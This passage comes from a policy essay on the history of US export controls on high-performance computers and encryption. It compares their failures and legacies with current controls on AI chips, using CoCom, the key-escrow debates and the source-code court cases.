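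The Defense Department did not do its own threat assessment before the limits rose. The Energy Department finished one on nuclear weapons in June 1998, nearly two and a half years after the new rules took effect. It found that fast computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests, while a country new to nuclear weapons could design simple ones on personal computers. In *High Performance Computers* (1999), a select committee of the US House of Representatives judged that China was already using fast computers for nuclear weapons work, and described recently acquired American workstations as a major increase in China's computing power.

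In 1998 GAO also concluded that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to Tier 3 countries from foreign sources without restrictions. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the foreign market and had to obey American rules, and Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had similar controls.

The later increases had the same weaknesses. The president's August 2000 report covered 22 military uses of computers, although a study commissioned by the government listed 172 at speeds up to the new limit. Forty-seven of those ran on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the president was about to release to civilian buyers. For the 2002 increase, the president's report named ten companies that would be selling the 32-processor Itanium server early that year. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of them, Unisys, was making it. Commerce officials had not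 formally studied foreign supply, because the industry had made its case informally.

Neither the president's report nor the export regulations defined "widely available". McLoughlin and Fergusson found in 2006 that "controllable" had no definition in law or regulation either. Officials could therefore say that a computer met the test without saying how many sales or suppliers that required. The Defense Department officials who prepared the 2002 report told GAO that the new limit was determined by the market and what the administration thought it could control, rather than by military uses.

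The State Department agreed that the analysis behind the decision had gaps, but maintained that the computers were beyond effective control anyway. It said weapons designers could do most of their work on uncontrolled machines, only somewhat more slowly. The Commerce Department complained that the three questions in the 1997 law did not cover clustering.

GAO was right about procedure, since the law required an analysis that nobody had done. It did not show that a lower limit would have worked, and its own 2000 report suggests otherwise. But clusters took extra time and labour to build, so a licence requirement that forced a weapons programme to build them still delayed it. When the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS, buyers could get the same power in a finished machine with the manufacturer's support. The government gave up the benefit of that delay without knowing how large it was, because nobody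 had measured it.

### Weighted TeraFLOPS

By 2001 GAO and two expert panels had called for an end to MTOPS. In January of that year, President Clinton said he supported ending the computer controls altogether, but the 1997 law still required controls based on MTOPS. A new formula, adjusted peak performance, replaced MTOPS in April 2006, after the 40 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, had agreed on it. It is measured in Weighted TeraFLOPS (WT), and one teraflops is a trillion floating-point operations a second.

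The new formula counts only high-precision arithmetic (64 bits or more) and multiplies the result by a weight that depends on the type of processor. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a list of numbers at once, get a weight of 0.9, and all others get 0.3. The first limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT), which a computer with vector processors reached at about 0.83 teraflops and one with other processors reached at 2.5.

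The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why the bureau replaced MTOPS. MTOPS had treated cheap clusters and specially built vector machines alike, although the vector machines were much better at some important military calculations. It also counted the short, low-precision operations that ordinary chips performed for graphics and sound, which could double a machine's apparent scientific power. The new formula fixed both problems and was easier to calculate.

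The choice of unit could not stop clusters from getting faster or help officials determine which speeds were dangerous. Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts already appeared on the Top500, a public list of the world's fastest computers. Partly for that reason, officials set the limit at 0.75 WT, which was high enough to exempt similar machines.

The new limit was also looser than the old one, though the change of unit made this harder to see. Since the 2002 increase, Commerce had licensed 29 computers for Tier 3 countries, with extensive conditions. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that 28 of them would need no licence under the new limit. Defense officials had not documented how they arrived at 0.75, and the president's report again left out most military uses. The Defense Department replied that a complete list was impractical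 because there were so many uses and computing was changing so fast. The department had also come to expect less of the control, saying it could "only limit access to the most efficient and reliable computers".

### What remains of the control

The new limit rose as the old one had. The government announced increases in 2011, 2012 and 2016. The notices include *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011, reposted by Visual Compliance) and two from the Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

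By 2022 the limit stood at 29 WT, and commercial database servers for banks and hospitals were about to pass it. The Wassenaar countries agreed to raise it to 70 WT, which they expected to leave room for "a few years' growth". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) put this into American law. The bureau expected no change in the number of licence applications, because the new limit only kept pace with the technology. The Secretary of Commerce still had to send Congress the report that the 1997 law requires.

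Most of the old structure is still in place. The Bureau of Industry and Security's current rule lets Tier 1 countries, which now include most of the old Tier 2, buy computers of any speed without an individual licence. Tier 3, which still includes China, Russia, India and Israel, has no such exemption for computers above the limit. Licence applications for sales there must include a security plan for the computer, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, which it last checked in August 2026. A separate set of rules limits AI chips.

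However, the limit came to mark the top of the commercial market, and a weapons programme could do most of its work below it. In 2001 the Energy Department concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be significantly useful to Chinese nuclear weapons designers. The limit for China was by then 85,000 MTOPS, and a year later it was 190,000. The Defense Department could meet 98% of its own military computing needs with machines at or below that level. Progress in commercial computing had not made a 10,000-MTOPS machine any less useful for designing a warhead. A limit that follows the market can still identify the most powerful machines for closer inspection, but it cannot stop buyers from obtaining a fixed military capability.

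## Why did limits on encryption exports fail?

For most of the 1990s, American companies could easily export encryption only if it was weak. The government measured strength by key length, and from 1992 it quickly approved encryption with keys of up to 40 bits. Officials repeatedly raised the speed limit on exported computers, but they didn't change the 40-bit limit until the end of 1996. In January 2000 they largely stopped using key length to decide what companies could export.

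### Why each added bit doubles the work

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so a key of n bits has 2^n possible values. If the scrambling method has no weakness, an eavesdropper has to try keys until one works, which on average means trying half of them. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys and therefore the work.

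A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, uses a 56-bit key with about 72 quadrillion possible values, or 65,536 times as many. A 128-bit key has 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as many possible values as a 40-bit key.

Blaze, Diffie and colleagues pointed out in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (1996) that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key. A software company therefore saved almost nothing by making a weak product, and its customers had no reason to want one.

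### Encryption as a munition

Until late 1996 the State Department regulated most encryption as a munition. An exporter needed a licence that named both the product and the customer. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains that this suited commercial software badly because approval took weeks or months, and a company that sold through resellers often didn't know who the final customer was. The department could also refuse a licence even when the buyer could easily get the same thing from another country.

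The 40-bit limit came from a 1992 deal between the Commerce Department, the software company RSA Data Security and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and advised on export licences. Products with keys of up to 40 bits got streamlined approval if they used one of two approved ciphers. Exporters of anything stronger had to apply case by case. The State Department allowed some exports of DES, mainly to banks and to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

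No law limited the encryption Americans could use at home. But the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and making two versions of a product was expensive, so many companies sold the weaker, exportable version everywhere. Diffie and Landau argue that the government came to use the controls at least as much to limit strong encryption at home as to limit it abroad.

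Neither businesses nor the NSA can have liked the 40-bit limit. Diffie and Landau estimated that in 1992 a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month, which was much too soon for a company's product plans or personnel records. Yet even weak encryption would have caused trouble for the NSA if enough people had used it, because interception equipment has to select which messages to record within a fraction of a second, too little time to search for a key.

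### What it cost to break a short key

The browser company Netscape sold a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and exported one with 40-bit keys. In July 1995 a programmer posted a recording of a session encrypted with the export version and challenged others to read it. A month later, a French researcher working alone found the key by using the idle time of 112 workstations for eight days, and another group found it at about the same time. Later that month, volunteers who shared the work over the internet broke a second session in under 32 hours. In January 1996 an MIT student broke one in less than eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer, using $584 of computing time. Netscape had estimated that breaking a session would cost at least $10,000.

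Blaze and six other cryptographers and computer scientists published their report the same month. A software trade group had paid for the meeting at which they worked. They calculated how long attackers with different budgets would need to find a key, using either programmable chips that anyone could buy or chips designed for the purpose.

| Attacker's budget | Hardware | Average time for a 40-bit key | Average time for a 56-bit key |
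|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | One programmable chip | 5 hours | 38 years |
| $10,000 | Programmable chips | 12 minutes | 556 days |
| $300,000 | Programmable chips | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |
| $300 million | Custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds |

If the owner kept the programmable chips busy for three years, each 40-bit key would cost 8 cents to find and each 56-bit key $5,000. With custom chips, a 56-bit key would cost $38.

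To see how fast this protection was wearing away, suppose that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, which is the rule of thumb the group used. After each doubling, an attacker with the same budget can search twice as many keys in the same time, and can therefore break a key that is one bit longer. Over t years the gain is:

extra bits = t / 1.5

At that rate, a decade of progress lets attackers break keys 6.7 bits longer for the same money, and makes any given key about a hundred times cheaper to break. An attacker with $10,000 of programmable chips needed 556 days to find a DES key in 1995 and would need between five and six days in 2005. Over 20 years the gain is 13.3 bits, which Blaze and colleagues rounded up to 14.

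An attacker could gain even more by changing hardware. The programmable chip in their example tested keys 1,000 times as fast as a personal computer at about a tenth of the price. This gave anyone willing to buy the chips a gain of more than 13 bits, or about 20 years of doubling. Custom chips added another seven bits.

The group's figures also show why the two sides could not just agree on a better limit. For protection in 1995, the group recommended 55 bits against a small business, 70 against a big company and 75 against an intelligence agency. These figures seem to leave room for a key that the NSA could break and a criminal couldn't, but only for short-lived secrets. For secrets that had to last 20 years, the group added 14 bits. A key that would still be safe from a big company in 2015 therefore needed 84 bits, nine more than the group recommended against an intelligence agency in 1995.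 For new systems, the group recommended at least 90.

### The 1998 DES machine

DES was the next step up from 40-bit keys. According to *The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998), officials were still denying in June 1998 that anyone outside government could build a machine to break it. By then the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, had nearly finished one. On 15 July 1998 its machine won a public contest by finding a DES key in 56 hours. EFF reported that the machine took less than a year to build, cost less than $250,000 and tested more than 88 billion keys a second.

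The machine found the key after searching only about a quarter of the possible keys. At that speed, an average search would have taken about four and a half days. That was still much faster than the earlier record of 39 days, set by tens of thousands of computers working together over the internet, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*.

EFF's machine was also much slower than Blaze and colleagues had predicted. They had expected an attacker with $300,000 of custom chips to need only three hours, partly because their estimate left out most of the cost of designing the chips. Rambus, which later bought one of the firms behind the machine, says most of EFF's budget went on one-time research and design. A second machine would have been much cheaper, and EFF published the design as a book. John Gilmore, who led the project, said that practically anyone else could now build one too, according to the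 book's publisher, O'Reilly.

Falling costs affected encryption controls differently from controls on computer exports. A weapons laboratory that wanted a faster computer could wait until such machines were common and the limit had risen. Strong encryption was already available in free programs that ran on ordinary personal computers, and it stayed secure as costs fell. The weak encryption that companies were allowed to export became cheaper to break, so it protected buyers a little less each year.

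### Free software

The best-known free program was Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which the programmer Philip Zimmermann released in 1991 for encrypting email and files. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. It soon spread abroad, and in 1993 the US Customs Service opened an investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the whole program as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan, and the government did not try to stop it. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason.

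PGP proved that the government could not keep strong encryption within the country, but it did not put strong encryption into general use. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed 11 participants in the disputes, and several remembered the program as too difficult for ordinary people. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired President Clinton's committee on encryption, called PGP "background noise" in policy discussions. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, said the agency expected amateurs and small companies to make mistakes it could exploit. The agency worried much more about companies such as Microsoft building good encryption into products everyone used.

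Diffie and Landau give free software more weight, but their argument is about operating systems and other large programs whose source code (the instructions programmers write) was public. A company could leave encryption out of such a program to satisfy the export rules, and programmers abroad could then add it. This was far harder with a closed product like Windows. The export rules depended on each program having one manufacturer whom the government could hold responsible, and open-source software often had none.

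### Foreign products and lost sales

Other countries had their own encryption companies. A software trade association counted 143 foreign products in 1993. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 from 35 countries, an increase of 149 in about 18 months. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. The United Kingdom made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. Countries such as Estonia and South Korea had recently joined the list. Hoffman and colleagues judged the foreign products to be, on average, as good as the American ones.

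The researchers counted products rather than sales, and they had found most of the new products by searching the web. Americans for Computer Privacy, one of the industry groups that the Commerce Department consulted on the rules, partly funded their work. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, concluded that American companies still dominated the world software market. It also found that some foreign products might be less secure than their labels claimed, but customers couldn't tell and sometimes chose them over American products anyway.

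The German company Brokat showed how the rules could cost American companies sales of other products as well as encryption. German banks wanted stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and Brokat supplied it. Within about four years, Brokat had half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, and the rest came from business that encryption had helped it win.

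Estimates of the total loss were much less reliable. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) cites a 1998 projection by the Economic Strategy Institute that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. Such a wide range suggests that nobody knew much about the likely loss. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at the industry's claims about foreign markets. The NSA was poorly placed to dispute those claims because it was not seen as a source of market research.

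The law required the president to report on foreign availability before raising the limit on computer exports. Under President Clinton's executive order of November 1996, however, an encryption exporter could not use foreign availability to demand a licence, though officials could consider it if they wished. The order, which the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) quotes, declared that encryption exports could harm national security even where buyers could get comparable products elsewhere.

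### The Clipper chip

The administration knew that a limit on key length was a poor long-term solution. In April 1993 it proposed key escrow, which would let people use strong encryption but give the government copies of their keys. Police with legal authority could then read a message however long its key was, so the falling cost of computing would not have affected key escrow as it did the 40-bit limit.

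The first version was the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Its cipher, Skipjack, was secret and had an 80-bit key. A panel of experts calculated that breaking Skipjack would take 36 years to become as cheap as breaking DES was in 1993, since Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer and each extra bit again added 18 months. The government would split each chip's key between two agencies, which would have to combine their halves before anyone could listen to a call. Using the chip was voluntary, but the government planned to buy enough of them to make it the standard.

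The government received 320 public comments on the proposal, and only two were favourable. In a March 1994 poll, 80% of Americans opposed it. Opponents did not want the government to hold the keys, and companies objected to an expensive chip that they could buy from only one supplier. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code the government held the keys to when many others were on sale.

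In mid-1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T who later worked on the key-length report, found that users could bypass the part of the chip that gave the government access and still use its strong encryption. Kehl and colleagues call this the "final death blow" to Clipper. Jarvis and Martin disagree, because the administration went on promoting key escrow for another three years and none of the people they interviewed thought Blaze's work had been decisive. Part of the disagreement is over whether "Clipper" refers to the chip, which had few buyers after 1994, or to the policy behind it, which continued.

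### Key recovery and the step to 56 bits

In its later proposals the government offered to let private companies hold the keys, and it began calling the arrangement "key recovery". It argued that businesses would want a spare key in case they lost their own. As an incentive, Vice President Gore announced in October 1996 that companies could export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop products with key recovery. Their licences would last six months, and the government could refuse to renew them if a company was not making progress. After the two years, the export limit for products without key recovery would return to 40 bits.

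Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA, formed an alliance to work on key recovery, and more than fifty eventually joined. Many of them may not have been sincere. Less than a year later, Jim Bidzos, who ran RSA, wrote in the *New York Times* that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives. He later recalled that some members had wanted to help and others had only wanted to avoid refusing outright.

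The key escrow plan depended on other governments adopting it, since few foreign customers would buy encryption products if Americans held the keys. In May 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 29 members were mostly rich countries, declined to support key escrow. The European Commission rejected it that October. A group of prominent cryptographers warned the same year that a key-recovery system on this scale would be less secure and much more expensive than ordinary encryption, and that nobody yet knew how to build one.

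Baker thought the commercial problem might have been solvable. A company could have left the keys for products sold in Turkey with someone in Turkey, where Turkish courts would control access to them. But the companies would have had to build the solution themselves, and they did not want to find one.

In September 1998 the government dropped the condition and let companies export 56-bit products to most of the world after a single review. EFF's machine had broken a 56-bit key two months earlier. The concession might have satisfied many people in 1996, when a National Research Council study requested by Congress recommended that products containing DES "should be easily exportable". But by 1998 customers had come to expect 128 bits, and Diffie and Landau call the change "too little, too late".

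American diplomats had one late success in December 1998, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to limit mass-market encryption software to 64 bits. Their earlier rules had set no limit on such software. But each country could decide how to apply the agreement, and European governments soon had a reason not to follow the American lead. A 1999 report for the European Parliament described how the United States and its allies were intercepting commercial communications, and many Europeans concluded that the purpose was to spy on their companies.

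### The courts

Three men sued the US government in the 1990s over its limits on encryption exports, and all three argued that source code is speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and makes it very difficult for the government to require a licence before someone publishes.

Phil Karn asked permission to export a book on cryptography and a disk containing the programs printed in the book. The State Department let him export the book but not the disk. Karn sued, and a federal court in Washington dismissed his case in 1996 because it considered the danger of exporting encryption a foreign policy question for the president.

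Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, had more success in court. He had written Snuffle, a short program that turned a hash function into a cipher. Hash functions are used to check whether data has changed, and the government let companies export them freely. In 1996 a district judge ruled that Bernstein's source code was speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The government moved control of encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and the judge struck down the new rules as well. A federal appeals court upheld that ruling two to one in May 1999, objecting that the rules set no firm deadlines for officials and gave rejected applicants no way to appeal in court.

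Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. A district court ruled against him in 1998, deciding that source code was too much like a working device to count as speech. An appeals court reversed that decision in April 2000.

None of these cases forced the government to end the limits. The appeals court withdrew its decision for Bernstein in September 1999 so that a larger panel of judges could rehear the case. That hearing never took place, because the government issued new rules in January 2000 and the court sent the case back for reconsideration. Junger won three months after the new rules were issued. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, which follows all three cases up to January 2001, shows that the courts had agreed on very little by then. But the government was at serious risk of losing in the Supreme Court,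 and Diffie and Landau think it was glad to avoid a ruling there.

### The liberalisation of January 2000

In 1999 a bill to free most encryption exports had 258 co-sponsors, more than half the House of Representatives. Five House committees approved versions of it, although two would have allowed strict controls to continue. On 16 September, before the House could vote, Vice President Gore announced that the Clinton administration would change the rules itself. By acting first, the administration avoided a law that would have limited its power to bring controls back. Gore was also running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley.

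The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. After one technical review, a company could export encryption of any key length to any non-government customer outside a few embargoed countries. It could also sell ordinary retail products to foreign governments. Some restrictions remained, mainly on network equipment and on other sales to governments. In June the European Union announced that it would end controls on encryption exports among its members and to close partners, and the United States relaxed its rules again to match.

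### Which cause did most?

Jarvis and Martin conclude that key escrow failed mainly because the industry feared losing its foreign customers. Most of the people they interviewed agreed. McConnell called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, did not think there was a single cause, but he said everyone understood that the policy could not work if the companies didn't want it to.

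Richard George, a technical director at the NSA, disagreed. He thought that industry had had little influence and that the court rulings had been the "main driver", together with public anger about privacy. McConnell, however, said that the policy papers sent to the president and senior officials had never treated the court cases as important. Baker thought that privacy groups could not have won alone but were very hard to beat once Silicon Valley was on their side.

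These interviews took place in 2021, more than twenty years after the events. Jarvis and Martin approached 55 people, and only about a fifth agreed to take part. The interviews were about the end of key escrow, which Jarvis and Martin date to around 1997. The limits on key length lasted another two years.

Diffie and Landau put the internet first among the reasons the export limits themselves failed. It created a demand for encryption that the government could not ignore, and it made software much harder to stop at a border. They also cite open-source software, the Bernstein case and the government's own needs as a customer. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, and companies would not put strong encryption into it unless they could export the same product. Diffie was not a neutral observer, since he had co-invented public-key cryptography (which lets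 strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key) and had testified against Clipper.

They also think that the intelligence agencies lost interest. The administration had publicly defended its policy by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. That led it towards proposals that would help the police, who read particular suspects' messages with a court order, and away from the bulk interception the NSA wanted. Diffie and Landau note in their 2002 article *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the NSA approved the liberalisation of 2000 even though it knew what it would lose.

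The order in which the government relaxed the limits supports the view that commercial pressure was the main cause. It relaxed them for banks in 1997, then for insurers, medical companies and online merchants in 1998, and for nearly everyone in 2000. These were the customers that American software companies were trying to reach. The courts may have affected the timing of the last step, but they cannot explain the earlier ones.

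Neither Jarvis and Martin nor Diffie and Landau list the falling cost of breaking keys among the main causes, and they seem to have been right. If computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months, the government could have kept keys as expensive to break as they were in 1992 by raising the 40-bit limit by two bits every three years, to about 45 bits in 2000. Customers were asking for 128 bits, because 40 had been too weak from the start and the stronger product cost no more to make. Cheaper computing did help the companies make their case. Once a student could break the export version of a browser for $584, the companies no longer had to persuade anyone that foreign customers had a reason to shop elsewhere.

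## What replaced the encryption limits, and does the comparison hold for AI?

Since January 2000, American companies have been able to sell encryption of any strength to most of the world. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed this but required a technical review before sale, reports after export, and a check on sales to foreign governments. Officials have since dropped much of the paperwork, but parts of all three requirements remain.

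### The rules since 2000

Companies now export most encryption under a licence exception, which lets them ship a controlled product abroad without applying for a licence under certain conditions. Under the 2000 rules, a company submitted its product for classification and could start selling to non-government customers 30 days later unless officials told it otherwise. The bureau said it would use these reviews to sort products into legal categories, not to delay or refuse sales. A company could lengthen the keys in a product it had already submitted by certifying in a letter that nothing else about the encryption had changed.

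Programmers who published their source code needed no review and only had to send the bureau the web address or a copy of the code. Posting the code did not by itself count as knowingly breaking an embargo, even if someone in an embargoed country downloaded it.

The government kept relaxing the rules. The Bureau of Export Administration's second *Revisions to Encryption Items*, issued that October, ended the 30-day wait for customers in the European Union and eight other countries. In 2002 the bureau, by then called the Bureau of Industry and Security, stopped requiring sales reports on mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits. A 2010 rule in the Federal Register removed the 30-day wait for most mass-market products.

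The latest big change came in March 2021, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021). Programmers no longer have to send a notice when they publish encryption code, unless it uses "non-standard cryptography", meaning proprietary or unpublished methods. The bureau expected this to cut notices by 80%. It also dropped the yearly report for many mass-market products. About 75% of those reports covered only mass-market products, and an estimated 80% of these used standard methods, so the bureau expected 60% fewer reports. The law firm Goodwin (2021) called the end of most notices a "subtle but important win for free speech".

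The table summarises the current rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* and the bureau's list of remaining licence requirements.

| What the company exports | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Published source code using standard methods | Nothing |
| Most mass-market products using standard methods | Classify the product itself |
| Other less sensitive products | Classify the product itself and report once a year |
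| Non-standard cryptography, forensic tools, and encryption chips or software libraries that are not mass-market | Submit the product to the bureau and, for most countries, wait 30 days |
| High-capacity network equipment, quantum cryptography, tools for attacking networks | Submit the product, report sales twice a year, and get a licence for some or all government customers outside a list of mainly allied countries |

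The exception does not apply to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. Key length still matters slightly because the main controls begin above 56 bits, but nearly all modern encryption exceeds that. The Bureau of Industry and Security now tells exporters that no level of encryption is "unexportable" under the exception.

The government gave up trying to keep strong encryption from foreigners in general, but it can still refuse particular customers and still learns how the more sensitive products work. A reviewer at Fort Meade, where the NSA is based, sees every report and classification request. The government has given up some of this information, though, and no longer receives notice of most published code.

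### Export-grade encryption in 2015

The old limits kept causing harm long after they ended. In the 1990s, software companies built weak "export-grade" modes into the programs that secure connections between browsers and websites. Many programs still had these modes fifteen years later, partly to connect to very old software.

Researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK in March 2015 and a related one, Logjam, in May. Both let an attacker who controlled part of the network between a user and a website make the connection use export-grade keys, even though both ends supported strong encryption. FREAK affected Apple's and Android's browsers, among others, and websites including the NSA's public site.

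The weak keys were 512-bit public keys, which computers use to set up a secure connection. They are much weaker than their length suggests because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every value. Researchers needed several months and hundreds of computers to break one in 1999, but by 2015 they could do it in hours with about $100 of rented computing. Browser makers and website operators then had to remove modes that no law had required for fifteen years.

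Limits on chip sales do not leave this kind of weakness behind. A slower chip gives the same answers as a faster one, only later, and its owner is no easier to spy on. A closer parallel would be a reporting or shut-off feature that a government required in every AI chip. A flaw in that feature would stay in the hardware even after the government changed its policy.

### Lewis's case against export controls

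James Lewis, in a commentary for the think tank CEPA, argues that American export controls have often hurt American companies without denying much to rivals. In his account, foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the encryption limits ended, after which the Americans came to dominate internet software.

He says much the same happened with satellites. Until 1997 the United States let China launch American-made satellites. This helped China improve its rockets, but it also let dozens of American experts inspect them. The United States then blocked the sales, including sales of European satellites with American parts. The European Union subsidised its own component makers, foreign manufacturers advertised products as free of American controls, and China carried on with its Long March rockets. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) reports that American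 firms' share of the world satellite market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005.

The satellite example is stronger than the encryption one. The 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American companies still dominated the world software market while the limits were in force, so Lewis probably overstates how far foreign competitors had displaced them. Lost sales also don't measure how much a control slowed its target. Lewis accepts that controls can make a rival's programmes more expensive and its products worse, but he thinks the effect is too small to justify the damage.

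He expects the same to happen to chip controls. The speed limits on computers kept going out of date, buyers combined slower chips, and the restrictions encouraged China to invest in its own chip industry. But he considers the controls on some military jet engine components a success. Those controls covered the know-how for making the components as well as the components themselves.

Advanced chips may be more like jet engines than encryption. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) calls the chip supply chain the most complex industrial system in history. Lind and Mastanduno, who are sceptical of the controls, quote the analyst Emily Kilcrease as saying that practically no chip can be made without some American tools or design software. By 2025 China was making chips with older lithography machines, but a smaller share of them worked than at TSMC, the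 leading Taiwanese manufacturer.

Chips are also harder to smuggle in quantity than encryption software was. One copy of PGP taken abroad could supply a whole country because anyone could copy it again, whereas smugglers have to find, buy and move every chip. The amount smuggled is still large, with journalists reporting about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips smuggled into China.

Buyers of foreign encryption usually gave up little, but buyers of weaker chips need more of them to do the same work. One expert quoted by Lind and Mastanduno estimated that a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version made for export to China, to do the work of 1,000 H100s. Algorithmic progress can offset this disadvantage for a fixed capability. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the Chinese company can use 1,000 H800s to match a model built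 with 1,000 H100s about a year later, though the American company will have improved by then as well.

### What CoCom achieved

The Cold War provides a longer record of controls on physical goods. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members negotiated lists of banned goods and could ask for exceptions.

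Lind and Mastanduno find that controls meant to be narrow tended to grow. Civilian and military industry overlapped, presidents used trade restrictions to punish Soviet behaviour, and members of Congress attacked officials who let too much through. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on controlling personal computers sold all over the world. As the lists grew, officials had more to enforce and allies had more reason to ignore them. The chip controls have grown too. In October 2023, for example, the United States added licence requirements for another 43 countries.

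The Soviet Union also got much of the technology it wanted. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 KGB officers were working abroad to steal it. The Defense Department calculated that the Soviet effort had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 in about a decade. In the best-known case, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg sold the Soviets advanced milling machines, which a shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers.

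Allies also quarrelled over the controls. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States applied its sanctions to European companies supplying a Soviet pipeline, and European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions. Lind and Mastanduno expect worse disputes over China. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

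Galeev and Sastry judge CoCom more favourably in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. They write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", although much of their article is about evasion. Using Soviet archives, they describe agencies bidding against each other for the same smuggled machines. A truck factory, the state tourist company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all tried to get the same IBM computer.

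Their verdict needs more support than they give it, because a badly run economy could have kept the Soviets behind even without an embargo. Some evidence supports the more modest claim that the embargo contributed to the delay. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. He was judging his own programme, but the economist Philip Hanson also thought that the embargo had "probably" delayed Soviet military progress. The two articles disagree partly about what counts as success. CoCom did not stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, but it may well have slowed Soviet progress.

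Encryption controls could not have achieved even that, since PGP was free to download the year before the 40-bit limit began. Chip controls can still buy time, but probably less than CoCom did. Both articles point out that Chinese companies compete in world markets and that China can recruit foreign engineers, advantages the Soviet Union mostly lacked. Lind and Mastanduno also argue that Chinese companies are much better at absorbing the technology they obtain, and that scarcity may be pushing them to train models more efficiently. They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model rivalled leading American models in January 2025. If Lind and Mastanduno are right, chip controls could speed up the algorithmic progress that makes the controls less effective.

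### Speech and privacy

The plaintiffs in the encryption cases argued that source code is speech, but nobody can argue that about chips. A government that restricts chip sales therefore avoids the constitutional problem the Clinton administration faced.

A paper describing a new training method has the strongest claim to protection, and the method's source code has a claim nearly as strong. The claim for model weights is less clear, because they are long lists of numbers that people cannot read as they would a program. Even the appeals court that sided with Daniel Bernstein, in a decision it later withdrew, stressed that it was not treating all software as expressive.

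Controls on hardware can still conflict with other rights. Bernabei and colleagues expect companies to object on privacy grounds if governments use features built into chips to check how AI developers use those chips. They compare this to the FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple unlock a suspect's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone before a court could decide whether Apple had to help.

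### Protection for users and risks to others

Strong encryption reduces the number of messages that police and intelligence agencies can read, but it mainly protects the people who use it, and it still protects them when criminals have it too. This made it fairly easy to argue for wide access, and the FREAK and Logjam attacks later showed how limits on encryption could harm people who had nothing to hide from the government.

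AI is closer to encryption in some uses than in others. Restricting a model that finds software flaws may leave defenders exposed, because companies can use it to repair their systems. But someone who used a model to make a biological weapon could harm a great many people, and the victims' own copies of the model would not stop the disease. The case for denying access is therefore stronger for some AI capabilities than it ever was for encryption, even where denial is just as hard to enforce.

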